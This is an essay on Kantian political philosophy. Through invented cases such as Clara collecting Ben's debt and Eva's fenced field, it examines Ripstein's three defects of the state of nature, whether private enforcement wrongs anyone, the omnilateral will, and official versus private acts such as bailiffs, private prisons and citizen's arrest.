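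Whether David is dangerous makes no difference. In one of Ripstein's examples, a man with weapons and trained guard dogs can take his neighbour's goods and keep his own safe. The neighbour may be wise to put up with it, but then who keeps what depends on who is stronger. Kindness would not solve this either, since nobody has a duty to forgive people who take her things, or to assume that others will forgive her.

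This differs from the similar-sounding problem that Thomas Hobbes raised in *Leviathan* (1651), which is strategic. Two people would both gain from an exchange, but whoever performs first may get nothing in return, so nobody performs and contracts become impossible in practice. People can often deal with this problem without a state by building up a reputation, exchanging goods in small instalments, or cooperating until the other side cheats.

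Suppose Eva has traded with David for twenty years, he has never cheated her, and she is almost certain he never will. On Hobbes's analysis, she has good reason to perform first. Ripstein's Kant can agree that this would be sensible but deny that anyone may force her to do it. Her security depends on David continuing to choose honesty. If she defers to his claims on that basis, she serves his purposes, which she may do but has no duty to do. Ripstein treats performing first under a contract as one instance of a problem that arises whenever one person defers to another's claim to something the claimant is not holding.

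If nobody has a duty to defer, nobody may force others to defer, which is why acquired rights are provisional. According to Ripstein, a provisional right entitles you to use force to keep a thing while it is in your physical possession, since nobody can take it from you without interfering with your body. Eva may hold on to her spade if David tries to pull it from her hands. If she leaves it by the gate and he walks off with it, she still has a claim to it in anticipation of public law that would make the claim conclusive, but she may not enforce that claim.

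Other interpreters make provisional rights stronger or weaker than this. Lorenzo Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, an Oxford thesis on political authority, treats them as bare permissions, so Eva wrongs nobody by having the spade, but nobody has a duty to leave it alone. He notes that Byrd and Joachim Hruschka consider provisional rights just as binding as conclusive ones. Hanisch reports that Alan Brudner, by contrast, holds that a claim from the state of nature places no limit on a later legislature. If the legislature rejects the claim, there was never a right for it to override. Suppose the valley acquired a parliament that wanted to redistribute the land. It would be taking Eva's field from her on Byrd and Hruschka's view, but only declining to give her one on Brudner's.

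Ripstein gives an executive the task of providing assurance, mainly through remedies rather than the threat of punishment. He argues that a right survives its violation, just as someone who is late for a noon meeting with you still has to turn up. If David takes Eva's spade and a public officer makes him return it or pay for it, she has what she had all along. This also makes theft rather pointless, though Ripstein treats that as a secondary benefit. Unlike the guard dogs, a public threat doesn't make Eva serve David's private purposes when she restrains herself, because the law protects everyone's property.

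No actual executive recovers everything, however. Niko Kolodny observes that the state does not deprive him of the power to trespass on his neighbour's yard. To do that, it might have to fit him with a bracelet that incapacitated him as soon as he willed an invasion. Elijah turns this into an objection to the whole theory, arguing that if a state is legitimate only when it guarantees each person exclusive use of what is theirs, then no realistic state is legitimate. Thomas Sinclair adds that appealing to remedies does not help, because the police don't solve every theft, and a victim gets nothing back from a thief who is never found.

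Sinclair himself proposes that people need equal assurance, not complete assurance. Their assurance is equal when nobody can expect more respect for their rights than anyone else can. He accepts the odd consequence that a state could meet this standard even if everyone were certain to have their pocket picked. Elijah objects that, on this view, a government unable to stop a crime wave in the cities would have a duty to let crime rise in the countryside until the risks were equal again. This is a serious objection to making equal risk a condition of legitimacy, but it doesn't undermine the idea that a state should not protect some people's rights and neglect others'.

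Elijah prefers a suggestion by the philosopher Marie Newhouse, who thinks the usual reading mistakes what the assurance is about. On her reading, Eva needs to know that David has the same duties towards her as she has towards him, not how he will behave. A law that binds them both gives her that assurance even if the police are slow. But section 8 fits the usual reading better, because Kant writes there that only a common and "powerful" will can provide the assurance, and a will does not need power merely to bind people equally.

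### Disputes in good faith

Suppose finally that the valley has a rule of acquisition and someone to enforce it. People must still judge how general rules apply to particular cases. In Elijah's example, someone sells a house on the understanding that the buyer gets the fixtures and the seller keeps the movable goods, and the two then disagree about which of these the gazebo is. They could adopt a further rule that anything fastened to the ground is a fixture, but somebody would have to judge whether the gazebo is fastened firmly enough. Kant argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that if people needed a rule for applying every rule, they could never apply any. At some point they must judge without a further rule, and two people may judge differently.

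Suppose, for example, that David and Eva agree that a stream marks the boundary between their land for 200 metres. Over several years the stream moves 4 metres towards David's house, and then a flood moves it another 8 metres overnight. Eva thinks the boundary is wherever the stream is, so she has gained a strip 12 metres wide, or 2,400 square metres. David thinks the rule referred to the stream as it was when they settled, so she has gained nothing. A neighbour suggests that boundaries follow slow changes but not sudden ones, which would give Eva 800 square metres and leave David the other 1,600.

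All three answers apply the rule reasonably. Better drafting would have prevented this dispute but not the next one. If the valley's residents adopted the neighbour's version, they would soon be arguing about whether a two-week thaw is sudden. David and Eva could take 1,200 square metres each, but equal division is another rule that neither has to accept. On Ripstein's account, neither has a duty of right to yield to the other. Eva may decide that a strip of mud is not worth a quarrel, but then the boundary depends on how much she cares about the strip.

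Ripstein contrasts Kant with Locke and with recent writers such as Jeremy Waldron. Locke also wanted judges to settle disputes, but he thought that moral questions had definite answers, which people missed or disagreed about. The recent writers start from the fact that people disagree and need some decision or other. The Kantian argument starts from the nature of a right. A right to the strip has to limit David and Eva in the same way, and it can't do so while each applies their own version of it. This does not entitle every dissenter to a hearing. Ripstein says that someone who "disagrees" that murder is prohibited presents a factual threat, and that the proper response is force, not an argument.

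The same reasoning explains why people cannot set their own standard of care. Suppose David burns stubble near Eva's barn. He leaves 5 metres of bare earth between the stubble and the barn, honestly thinks this is plenty, and burns the barn down. If he only had to do his best, Eva's safety would depend on his ability and judgment. She would have less protection against a clumsy neighbour than against a skilful one, and none against a neighbour too foolish to see the danger. Ripstein therefore holds that David must take the care that an ordinary reasonable person would take, whatever he thinks of his own precautions. Eva's opinion can't set the standard either, or a nervous neighbour could forbid him to light any fire.

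The main problem is that David and Eva could both act in good faith, know everything there is to know about stubble fires, and still disagree about whether reasonable care means 5 metres or 20, because there is no correct distance for them to discover. Since neither can decide this for the other, they need a court, which has authority from everyone to apply the law to particular cases. The court does not need a complete code, and Ripstein allows that it may build up its answers from precedent, but it must give a single answer that is not merely David's or Eva's.

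### How the defects affect Clara

The argument about acquisition hardly applies to Clara's case. Ben borrowed the money, so his duty comes from an agreement he made and was not imposed on him by a stranger. The argument applies only indirectly, in that Anna could lend only what she already owned.

The argument about disputes applies if Ben says he settled the debt by mending Anna's roof. If he admits that he owes the 500 euros, it applies only to smaller matters, such as how long he has to pay. But Ripstein thinks it is beyond dispute that only a party to a contract has standing to compel its performance, and Clara is not a party to this one. She could answer that she is acting for Anna, who is glad of her help. But then she has at most the powers Anna could give her, and on Ripstein's reading Anna could not have collected the debt by force herself where there is no public law.

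Ripstein's reason for that is the lack of assurance, so this is the argument that applies even to an undisputed debt. If somebody empties Ben's store of firewood next week, he has no means of getting it back. Clara might promise to collect for him too. But her promise would be a contract, and where nobody may enforce contracts, Ben would have to rely on her goodwill. Ripstein makes the same point about pacts of mutual protection, which give people no security if the parties can't hold one another to them.

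One can fairly object that Ben has little standing to complain about a lack of assurance. Anna took the risk of performing first, which nobody could have required of her, and he is using the absence of courts to keep her money. A Kantian can reply that Ben may still have a duty of virtue to repay her, and that Anna may force him to submit with her to a common authority but may not force him to pay before one exists. This reply is consistent, but until they have a court it leaves the dishonest borrower better off than the trusting lender, and a reader who finds that intolerable has a reason to prefer Locke.

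Ben's position is even weaker if Newhouse is right about assurance. Anna and Clara have the same duties towards him as he has towards them, so on Newhouse's reading he already has all the assurance that private persons need from one another, unless nobody has duties about property before there is public law. A defender of Kant would then have to return to the argument about acquisition to show that there are no such duties before public law, but that argument barely applies to a debt that Ben himself took on.

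None of the three defects is present in the version of the story with a working court. The town has laws, its court would have ordered Ben to pay, and Ben can go to the same court if somebody steals his firewood, so he cannot complain that he lacks assurance. He can only complain that Clara did for herself what the town had authorised its court to do. The three defects explain why there must be public enforcement, but showing that nobody may compete with it takes a further step. Ripstein's account suggests one, which is that Clara acts on her private judgment in the town just as she did outside it, and the court's existence does not authorise her.

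### Three defects or one

Ripstein argues that the defects are distinct by imagining two of them solved and finding that the third remains. David and Eva can know who owns what and still lack assurance. Even with a reliable constable and no disputes, Eva's fence does not bind David unless a general law lets her acquire the field. Ripstein uses this to explain why government has separate branches. With an executive and a court but no legislature, for instance, officials would only be imposing their own choices.

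Elijah argues that there is only one defect, the inability of private persons to bind others. A judge who decides a hard case changes what the parties may do, so he needs the same kind of authority as a legislator, and a public that can make binding laws can also appoint judges. If Newhouse is right about what assurance means, binding laws supply that too. Elijah adds that Kant devotes most of his discussion to this problem, with two brief comments on assurance and a passing one on indeterminacy. His reading also removes the difficulty about trespassers, since a state is legitimate if it has the authority to bind its members, and perfect security is an ideal for it to work towards.

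The two are closer than they appear, since Ripstein also says that each defect reflects a difficulty about unilateral action and gives the legislature priority over the other branches. Elijah makes a good case that one kind of authority is necessary for solving all three problems, but this doesn't show that it is sufficient. If the valley had an excellent legal code and nobody to enforce it, Eva would still have to rely on David's honesty, even though the law required him to be honest.

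Other interpreters also treat a single problem as central, but they choose different ones. Hanisch reports that Waldron chooses the indeterminate content of rights in the state of nature, and Byrd chooses the lack of security. Byrd's reading is one of the weak ones, on which there is little to say against Clara.

### Whether the argument needs property

All of Ripstein's arguments start from things that people can acquire. He accepts that if nobody could own anything or make a contract, there would be no duty to live under public law, because nobody would have the standing to force anyone else into it. Once acquired rights have made a state necessary, the state also has to make law about people's bodies, because otherwise each person could resist its officers whenever that seemed right to him.

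*Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* rejects this dependence on property. The article relies on Kant's statement in section 42 that the duty to enter a civil condition follows "analytically from the concept of right", and on a passage in section 8 where he says that the idea of an external right already includes the idea of mutual obligation. But Kant also says in section 42 that the duty proceeds from private right. The article explains this by saying that private right supplies the objects to which the general idea of right applies, so the duty involves property but doesn't rest on any special difficulty about it. This reading is possible, but it depends on a structure of form and matter that the article says is nowhere explicit in the published *Doctrine of Right*.

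A more direct question is whether rights over the body have the same defects. Ripstein grants that they can be indeterminate. If you are standing at the edge of a cliff and I startle you with a loud shout, but don't touch you, it is unclear whether I have wronged you, and measuring how much air my shout pushed towards you won't help. Hanisch goes further, arguing that deciding how far your body's protection extends also decides what I may do, so people who decide this for themselves seem to bind others by their own choice, as Eva does with her fence. Brudner exempts the innate right from this problem because everyone has already approved it a priori, but Hanisch finds that explanation unconvincing.

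If Hanisch is right, even people who owned nothing would need public law. But the theory would then lose the one right that was supposed to hold firmly before any law exists, and with it the most obvious reason for a duty to create public law. Hanisch recognises this difficulty and tries to ground the duty in the institutions and practices of people already moving towards a rightful condition. It is hard to see how this would help with Kant's imagined world, which has no such institutions.

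### Sangiovanni's objection

In *Rights, Freedom, and Dependence*, Andrea Sangiovanni asks which ways of getting others to serve our interests are permissible, mentioning offers, contracts, lies, coaxing, manipulation and physical force. A theory built on independence should settle this question, but Sangiovanni argues that it can't, because the idea of not being subject to another's choice is too indeterminate to separate what is permitted from what is not. Valentini similarly objects that independence presupposes the rights it is meant to ground, but that objection is about the order of explanation rather than indeterminacy.

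Suppose Clara leaves the kitchen drawer alone and instead sits outside Ben's house every morning until he pays, or persuades the whole village to stop trading with him, or tells him falsely that the money is for Anna's doctor. In each case Ben pays because Clara wanted him to. Ripstein could say that the boycott leaves Ben independent because people may choose whom to deal with. But, as with the customers John lost to Sam, that answer assumes an entitlement, here the villagers' right to withhold their custom, that the idea of independence alone does not establish.

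Ripstein replied to both critics in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* (2012). He argued that they had misunderstood the Kantian idea of a right, and that such rights are partly indeterminate in a way that does not damage the theory. Elijah finds this persuasive and explains that indeterminacy might even be welcome, because if the idea of freedom settled everything by itself, nobody would need institutions to decide what belongs to whom.

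This answer gives a good reason for having institutions. If independence leaves open whether a boycott is permissible, somebody must decide, and the argument about disputes rules out Clara and Ben. The answer does less to show that independence can guide the institutions once they exist. A legislature that banned boycotts and one that allowed them could each claim to secure everyone's freedom under its own rules. The theory excludes some laws, such as one abolishing ownership, but it leaves a great many, and legislators will probably have to choose among them by considering people's interests, such as how badly Ben needs bread. Sangiovanni's objection is therefore another difficulty for Ripstein's demand for unity, but it does not help Clara when she takes the notes from the drawer, because that case is clear.

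## Who is wronged, and in what sense

Even if Clara had no authority to empty Ben's kitchen drawer, it doesn't follow that she wronged him. Kant seems to deny that she did, at least where there are no courts. In section 42 of the *Science of Right*, he writes that people who intend to go on living without public law "do each other no wrong" when they feud, in the wording quoted in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*. But he adds that they do "wrong in the highest degree", because they are willing to remain in a condition where nobody's possessions are safe from violence. If Clara and Ben are such people, Kant condemns what she did, but Ben has no complaint against her.

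### Formal and material wrong

Kant explains the distinction with an example from war. An army accepts the surrender of a fortress on agreed terms and then mistreats the garrison as it marches out. If the same thing later happens to that army's own soldiers, they cannot complain that anyone has wronged them. But Kant thinks everyone who behaves like this does wrong in the highest degree, because they take away the validity of the idea of right and leave everything to "savage violence".

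A material wrong takes from a particular person something that is theirs, such as their money or the use of their arm. A formal wrong lies in the condition or manner in which someone acts, so it need not take anything from any particular person. More precisely, Newhouse's *Can the State Be Materially Wronged?* defines an action as materially wrong if it is physically incompatible with other people's freedom, and as formally wrong if its maxim, the principle the person acts on, contradicts the concept of a rightful condition. An action can be wrong in both ways, as a burglary probably is, but someone who walks off with your umbrella by mistake does only a material wrong. Two clans that would rather fight than let a judge settle their disputes do a formal wrong even in a year when nobody gets hurt.

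The clans do wrong "in the highest degree" because they reject the only condition in which anyone could have a secure right to anything, however much or little damage they cause. A thief, by comparison, violates one person's right to one thing.

Kant applies the other phrase, "no wrong", only to people who intend to stay in a lawless condition, and his reason depends on this intention. Whatever one of them may do, the other may do too, "as if it were so by mutual agreement". The soldiers in his example similarly cannot complain, because of their own side's conduct. Read literally, then, the passage does not cover Ben if he has begged everyone to set up a court and promised to obey it. Ripstein's explanation is broader. He argues that without public law nobody has a right to exclude others from goods, so interfering with goods cannot wrong anyone, whatever Ben's attitude.

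### Three readings of the claim

The claim that private enforcement wrongs others could mean at least three things. If Clara enforces her rights against Ben on her own authority, she may wrong him by forcing her judgment on him, whether or not there are courts. She may wrong everybody by helping to keep all rights insecure. Or she may wrong Ben only if they live under public law.

The argument that Clara wrongs Ben everywhere is that he has an innate right to independence even without a legislature, and violating someone's right wrongs him. Varden describes two people who reach the same fishing spot on a mountain lake at the same moment. No answer to who should have it is objectively correct, but each has a right that the other not settle the matter by arbitrary force. *Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* quotes Rafeeq Hasan's definition of a strong reading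 of Kant, which includes the further claim that without a state nobody can claim to own a thing without wronging others. The article lists Flikschuh, Brudner, Ripstein and Weinrib as strong readers. But Hasan's definition requires a strong reader to accept only one of several claims, so the list doesn't show that all four would say Clara wrongs Ben.

Section 46 of Kant's text gives this reading some support. He writes there that when one individual decides something for another, it is always possible that he will wrong the other, which is weaker than saying that he always does.

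The reading also has a gap. The premises about private judgment show that Ben need not give way to Clara, but being free to resist someone is different from having a complaint against them. When two people head for the last empty bench in a park, neither has to give way, but the slower one is not wronged. The same could be true of Clara and Ben with the notes in the drawer.

They do not have that relation to Ben's body. If Clara prises the notes from his fist, she wrongs him in any condition. But he would still have no enforceable claim to damages for a broken finger, because she would have to pay them with things that nobody yet conclusively owns.

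In the drawer case, whether Clara wrongs Ben by taking the notes depends on how good his title to them is. Interpreters who think that provisional rights bind others fully, as Elijah says Byrd and Hruschka do, can say that she does. But then Anna's claim binds Ben just as fully, and it is hard to see what objection he could raise that Locke would not also have raised.

The same issue arises for Eva and her field in a dispute over what Kant called permissive laws, which are supposed to let people acquire things on their own initiative. On the common reading, which *Kant on Permissive Law* attributes to Reinhard Brandt and others, these laws permit wrongful actions, so Eva would wrong David by fencing the field even though she may do it for the time being. *Kant on Permissive Law* argues that these laws make genuine exceptions to prohibitions, and that an action that falls under an exception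 wrongs nobody. Neither reading plainly covers Clara, who is collecting a debt rather than taking possession of something unowned.

The idea that private enforcement wrongs everybody draws on an essay that Kant published in the same year as the *Doctrine of Right*, about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Varden's *Kant Lexicon* entry, *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, connects the essay with section 42. The liar does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to a helpful answer (see also Varden 2010). But the liar still does wrong in general, because Kant thinks a lie "makes the source of right unusable". Kant also describes the lie as "a wrong inflicted upon humanity generally" (quoted in Wright 2019). On Varden's account, people who feud do wrong in the same sense, by choosing to stay where justice is impossible.

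Capps and Rivers (2024) hold in *The Postulate of Public Right* that people owe it to each other to live under public law, and may legitimately coerce each other to do so. If that is right, a person who breaks this duty wrongs each of her neighbours, not just humanity at large.

But Clara's visit to the kitchen leaves everyone's rights about as insecure as before. Kant might not mind this, since he judges the liar by what the lie would bring about "as far as I can", whatever its actual effects. A bigger problem is that in Section 42 Kant blames people for being willing to remain without law, and Clara may not be willing. She may have spent years trying to persuade the village to appoint a judge, and be ready to hand every debt over to a court as soon as there is one. It's then unclear what formal wrong she commits by collecting a debt in the meantime.

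Ripstein makes most of the case for the remaining reading, on which Clara wrongs Ben only under public law. This reading takes "no wrong" at face value and explains why the words are true of goods, since a person cannot violate a right to exclude others that nobody has yet. Its weakness is that it makes a wrong to Ben depend on institutions that may have nothing to do with him. If a court opens in the village on Monday, Clara now wrongs him by doing what would not have wronged him on Sunday.

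### Four cases

The readings differ on Clara's case and on two new ones. In the first, there are no courts, but Ben accepts Clara as the village's debt collector and lets her take the money. In the second, Frida farms at the edge of a valley whose other inhabitants have founded a court. She deals with them every week and has never cheated or hurt anyone, but she refuses to submit to the court.

| Case | Private enforcement wrongs the person coerced | It wrongs everyone | It wrongs a particular person only under public law |
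|---|---|---|---|
| Clara empties the drawer, no courts | She wrongs Ben. | She wrongs everyone, and Ben no more than the rest. | She wrongs nobody in particular. |
| Clara empties the drawer, with courts | She wrongs Ben. | She wrongs everyone, and Ben no more than the rest. | She wrongs Ben. |
| Ben accepts Clara as enforcer, no courts | No wrong while he accepts her. | All who are content to live this way do wrong. | She wrongs nobody in particular. |
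| Frida refuses to join | She coerces nobody, so she wrongs nobody. | She wrongs everyone who has to deal with her. | She wrongs nobody in particular. |

Suppose that a year after Clara emptied the drawer, the village founds a court and Ben sues her for the 500 euros. If she wronged him, the judge should be able to say how, even if Ben gets nothing. That would be hard, because she didn't touch him, his title to the notes was only provisional when she took them, and he owed the same sum to Anna, who now has it. The judge could truthfully tell Ben that Clara acted without any authority and that he was free to bolt the door, but Kant's text doesn't support telling him that she owed him an apology.

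The one exception would be if Ben had offered to take the matter to a judge whom the whole village would appoint and obey, and Clara had refused because she was already sure of the answer. She would then wrong Ben in particular by refusing his offer, though not by taking the money. Ripstein says that a person who resists entering a rightful condition with you "wrongs you". Ben would likewise wrong Clara if he refused such an offer from her.

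Ben's complaint is much stronger where there is a court, because the notes are then conclusively his until he pays or the court orders him to. Clara therefore wrongs him more than she wrongs everyone else. The public also has a complaint, but of a different kind. Newhouse argues that a state cannot have acquired rights, because there is no independent authority to judge between it and its subjects, so nobody can wrong it materially. If Clara wrongs the town, she must do so formally, by acting on a principle that contradicts having a court at all. "I collect debts myself whenever I am sure of them" looks like such a principle. Varden says that people who attack public institutions wrong "everyone and no one in particular", and that their formal wrongs become punishable. Newhouse's test also limits this category. She suggests that homeless people who occupy nominally state-owned land may do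 no wrong of either kind, in which case neither damages nor punishment would be justified.

Kant holds in section 46 that no wrong happens to a person who consents, so Ben's acceptance of Clara as collector settles whether she wrongs him only for as long as he goes on consenting. Ripstein allows that people without public law may follow shared rules and take their disputes to someone they trust, but any of them may withdraw, and nobody may force them to stay. He adds that consent is itself a contractual right, so it isn't conclusive without public law. If Ben changes his mind while Clara is reaching for the drawer, his earlier agreement does not bind him. The verdict on the village is odd. If its people are content to live under Clara's honest arbitration for ever, section 42 implies that they do wrong in the highest degree, although none of them has a complaint. Kant would accept this, but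 it is hard to accept for anyone who doesn't already share his view of what rights need.

Frida's case is the hardest for anyone who thinks that only the person coerced is wronged, because she coerces nobody. Kant nevertheless allows her neighbours to force her to join. If force may be used only to hinder a hindrance to freedom, she must be hindering somebody's freedom. Capps and Rivers give the best account of how she does this. She owes it to each of her neighbours to submit with them to common laws, and until she does, every dispute they have with her ends with her judgment against theirs. The wrong is formal, but her neighbours are its victims and have the standing to compel her. This holds only because she cannot avoid dealing with them, so a true hermit would have no such duty.

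The view that Clara wrongs Ben only under public law gives the most defensible verdicts about property and debts. It must also allow that using force against a person's body, or refusing to live with them under common laws, wrongs that person with or without public law. A defender of Kant who accepts this view must concede that, where there are no courts, Clara can subject Ben to her private will without wronging him, if she takes the money while he is out and would gladly have left the job to a court. Kant has shown that she had no authority to make him pay, but many of his readers want to make a much stronger claim against her.

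### Harmless trespass

A sceptic might ask why anything in these cases counts as a wrong when nobody has lost anything. Even in the town with a court, Ben has only handed over money that he had to pay anyway, and Frida has never taken even an apple.

A person can be wronged without being harmed, as harmless trespass shows. A hiker finds Eva's hut empty, lets himself in with the key from under the mat, sits at her table for an hour and leaves everything as it was. She never finds out. Most people would say that he wronged her, though not seriously. Kant can explain why, because his definition of what is mine does not mention damage. In the opening section of *Private right*, the first part of his book, he says that a thing is mine if another person would wrong me by using it without my consent. For external things, this must be true even when I am absent. Ripstein likewise writes that people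 violate your rights if they interfere with your property "in any way".

The comparison fits Clara fairly well where there is a court. She walked into Ben's kitchen and took something of his, and he does not need to show that he is worse off. But Ben had a duty to pay, while Eva had no duty to let the hiker in. The cases would match if Eva had rented her hut to the hiker for the afternoon and then, out of spite, locked it. If he then let himself in, many people would feel that she had little to complain about. They might still think he should have gone to court first, but that objection rests on the court's authority, not on Eva's ownership.

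Trespass also requires an owner, and without public law Ben's title to the notes is only provisional. The comparison with trespass therefore cannot show that Clara wrongs him by emptying the drawer when there is no public law. It does apply to his body, because she would wrong him by touching him without permission, however gently.

Frida uses nothing that belongs to anyone, so the comparison with trespass does not fit her case. Perjury, which Varden mentions as a formal wrong that the law punishes, is a closer comparison. A witness who lies under oath about a detail that turns out not to affect the verdict still commits perjury, though neither party loses by it. The sceptic can answer that courts punish such lies because tolerating them would soon lead to more harmful ones. Likewise, people who answer to no court are dangerous on average, even if Frida is not, and the hiker broke a rule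 that prevents a good deal of damage when people generally keep it.

That is a respectable position, and no example of a harmless wrong will refute it, since the sceptic can explain each one by the harm that similar acts tend to do. But it implies that the hiker wrongs Eva only because other intruders would break the crockery. If she came home early and found him at the table, she would more likely object that the hut was hers. A sceptic who thinks she is confused about this can still object to private enforcers, but only on Locke's grounds, that they often make mistakes or go too far.

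## Why an official's act is supposed to differ from a private one

In the town with a working court, Anna could have sued Ben. A judge would have ordered him to pay. If he still refused, a bailiff called George would have gone to his house and taken 500 euros from the kitchen drawer. George is no wiser than Clara. He decides when to knock, whether to believe Ben's story about a lost key, and whether to start with the drawer or the savings in the attic. The judge, like Clara, read the loan agreement and made up her mind. If one person's judgment is not law for another, it is hard to see why the judge's or George's should be law for Ben.

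It doesn't help to say that officials follow the law, because people wrote the law too. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* cites Kant's remark that whoever gives a positive law chooses it and could have chosen another. So Ben is subject to somebody's choice at every level. A Kantian has to reply that officials use a power that does not belong to them, and can't reply that they have no will of their own or are better people than Clara.

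### Using a power that belongs to everyone

No private person can give George power over Ben, since nobody has such a power. Kant concludes that this power must come from everyone together, including Ben. He calls its source the omnilateral will, meaning the united will of all, in contrast to the unilateral will of one person or group.

Particular people still have to use the power, as Eva does when she fences her field under a general rule of acquisition. Ripstein calls this "a unilateral exercise of an omnilateral power". Similarly, George picks the day of his visit, but he doesn't decide whether people who lose in court have to pay.

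Eva may use her field for anything she likes, but George has no such freedom with his power. He holds a public office, a set of powers that the law defines and ties to a public purpose. The powers stay with the office when he retires. He can't sell them, lend them to his brother, or use them to recover money Ben owes him personally. If he takes 550 euros and keeps 50, he has no more authority to take the extra 50 than a burglar would.

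As an official, George also lacks most of the choices that made Clara's visit objectionable. Clara picked Ben's debt over a neighbor's, while George goes where the court sends him. The court acts only if Anna brings a claim, because on Ripstein's reading each person decides for herself whether to insist on her private rights. George still chooses between the drawer and the attic, but if he chooses badly, Ben can complain to a judge.

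Malcolm Thorburn, in *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion* (2015), turns this into a test with three conditions. When the state interferes with someone's person or property, it must be able to show that the act was the state's and not a private actor's, that it was done for a legitimate public purpose, and that it was necessary and proportionate. Clara arguably had a public purpose, since she was upholding a right, and her force was proportionate. But she fails the first condition, which on Thorburn's account is enough to condemn what she did.

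### What the omnilateral will is not

For Kant's argument to work, "the will of all" cannot mean what people actually want, though it sounds as if it does. Ben does not want George in his kitchen, and if the argument required Ben's actual consent, he could keep the money by refusing, as could anyone else who owed a debt.

The omnilateral will isn't the will of the majority, either. If sixty of the town's hundred residents want Ben to pay, their sixty private wills don't add up to authority over the other forty. Ripstein makes much the same point about the idea that "society" has chosen its rules of property, which leaves unexplained how society got the right to choose. This is Eva's problem with her fence on a larger scale. A legislature may decide by majority vote, but the vote binds people because the legislature already has authority, so the vote can't be the source of that authority.

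Ripstein rejects the most tempting alternative, a hypothetical bargain, because no private person may force you to do what you would have agreed to, unless you did agree. Perhaps Ben would have agreed to a system of courts and bailiffs if asked on a calm day, since he stands to gain from it, but he didn't actually agree. Similarly, a neighbour who repaints your fence while you are away can't make you pay by proving that you would have liked the price. Nor may other people force you to take part in an arrangement merely because it benefits you.

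The general will is more like a condition that must hold for people to be bound by one another's rights than a fact about anyone's wishes. A population can act as one only through institutions, and in that sense the legislature represents it. On Ripstein's account, everyone authorises the rule of law through such institutions. Particular laws draw their authority from that general authorisation, so people don't have to agree to each one.

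The need for an omnilateral will does not guarantee that one exists. Ripstein grants that showing why such a will is necessary is different from showing how it is possible. His explanation of how it is possible depends on the legislature, the executive and the courts working together.

### Why the branches have to be separate

Kant compares the three powers of a state to a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that ends in an action rather than a belief. For Ben's debt it would run roughly like this:

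1. Borrowers must repay on the agreed date, and the state may take the money from those who don't. (The legislature lays this down.)
2. A bailiff is available to take it. (The executive provides the means.)
3. So the bailiff may take 500 euros from Ben. (The court decides this.)

The steps are ordered by what depends on what rather than by when they happen, since George arrives after the judge has ruled. Ripstein explains that the verdict comes last because it turns a general permission to use force into a permission to use it in this case. Without the first step, George would have nothing to enforce and the judge would have nothing to apply.

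Suppose the town's mayor hears Anna and Ben, decides what the rule about loans should be, and collects the money herself. Even if she is fair, she made the rule for this case after seeing who was in it, so Ben is subject to her choice rather than to a law that existed before he and Anna spoke. She is in the same position as Clara, except that she holds an office. As Ripstein puts Kant's point, it might be prudent to obey such an executive, but its decisions have the same force as any other unilateral choice.

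Separating the branches is therefore part of what makes an official's act public, apart from any abuse it prevents. Kant held this view strictly enough to reject Athenian democracy. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he argues that a government that doesn't distinguish making laws from carrying them out has no proper form. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* notes that the *Doctrine of Right* makes a more modest claim, that an executive that also legislates acts on its own initiative and so not in accordance with law.

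Even the modest claim is demanding, since a single modern regulator often writes detailed rules, investigates breaches and imposes fines. A Kantian could accept this if a statute set the limits of those powers beforehand and an independent court could review their use. But the more of the rule the regulator fills in itself, the more it resembles the mayor, and there is no sharp point at which it has filled in too much.

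### Private prisons and private punishment

If office makes the difference, it matters whether a state can delegate its work to people who hold no office. The legal philosopher Alon Harel takes this up in *Why Law Matters* (2014), and Thorburn sets out and criticises Harel's argument. Harel thinks private prisons would be objectionable even if they were run perfectly, so the usual complaints that they are corrupt or hard to supervise miss the point. He argues that punishment communicates condemnation, that condemnation depends on who expresses it, and that only the state has the standing to condemn a crime on behalf of the whole political community.

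On Harel's test, a person acts for the state if political office-holders could in principle direct that person's conduct down to the last detail. A publicly employed prison guard is always open to such direction, even if it never comes. A contractor owes the state only what the contract specifies, and any contract, however long, leaves gaps that the contractor fills by private reasoning. Job titles don't matter on this test, and Harel allows that a private firm's employees could count as officials if they were really open to such direction.

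Thorburn agrees with the conclusion but doesn't think communication explains it. Governments hire advertising agencies to tell people to stop smoking, and nobody objects. Private people also often condemn criminals, but they may not lock them up. Hard treatment needs a public author because it takes away the prisoner's liberty or property.

Thorburn's *Constitutionalism and the Limits of the Criminal Law* (2011) had already used vigilantes to make a similar case against two leading theories of criminal law. Michael Moore holds that criminal justice exists to give wrongdoers what they deserve, which makes it hard to object in principle to a vigilante who punishes the right people by the right amount. Antony Duff holds that offenders answer to the political community, so a vigilante has no standing to call them to account. But churches and clubs also call their members to account, and they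 may not imprison anyone. Thorburn's Kantian alternative is that criminal law deals with people who put their own preferred arrangements in place of the law's, as a vigilante does even when his judgment is excellent.

Thorburn objects to private prisons because the state gives private actors discretion over other people's basic rights as a matter of routine policy. But discretion can't be the whole problem, because George has some too. A stronger objection is that when the contract doesn't cover a case, the directors of a prison company have a legal duty to consider their shareholders, so a decision about how to treat a prisoner is partly a decision about profit. Thorburn offers this only as an additional problem with real companies, but it fits the idea of an office tied to a public purpose better than the general point about discretion does.

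Debt collection shows how small the difference between an official act and a private one can be. John Gardner (2012) mentions in *Criminals in Uniform* that English law gives private bailiffs special permission to seize goods for judgment debts. Suppose George works for a private bailiff firm. If a court order fixes what he may take and he answers to the court for taking it, his act is still very different from Clara's. But if the firm pays him by the item, he has a private reason to take more goods.

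### Whether a citizen who makes an arrest becomes an official

Most legal systems let ordinary people use some force, for example to make an arrest or to defend themselves or others. In *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, Thorburn (2008) argues that people who do this are temporarily acting as public officials. He thinks the legal guarantee that each person is sovereign over her own affairs would be empty if anyone could decide to interfere with another person's life or liberty. Thorburn points out that the law usually lets private people stand in for officials only when none is available, and gives them narrower powers than the police have.

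Gardner holds nearly the reverse. He defends a doctrine from the Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, on which police officers are "citizens in uniform". An officer who breaks down a door answers to the ordinary courts for trespass, like anyone else, and has to plead any special permission she had. Gardner calls Thorburn's rival view "officials in plain clothes".

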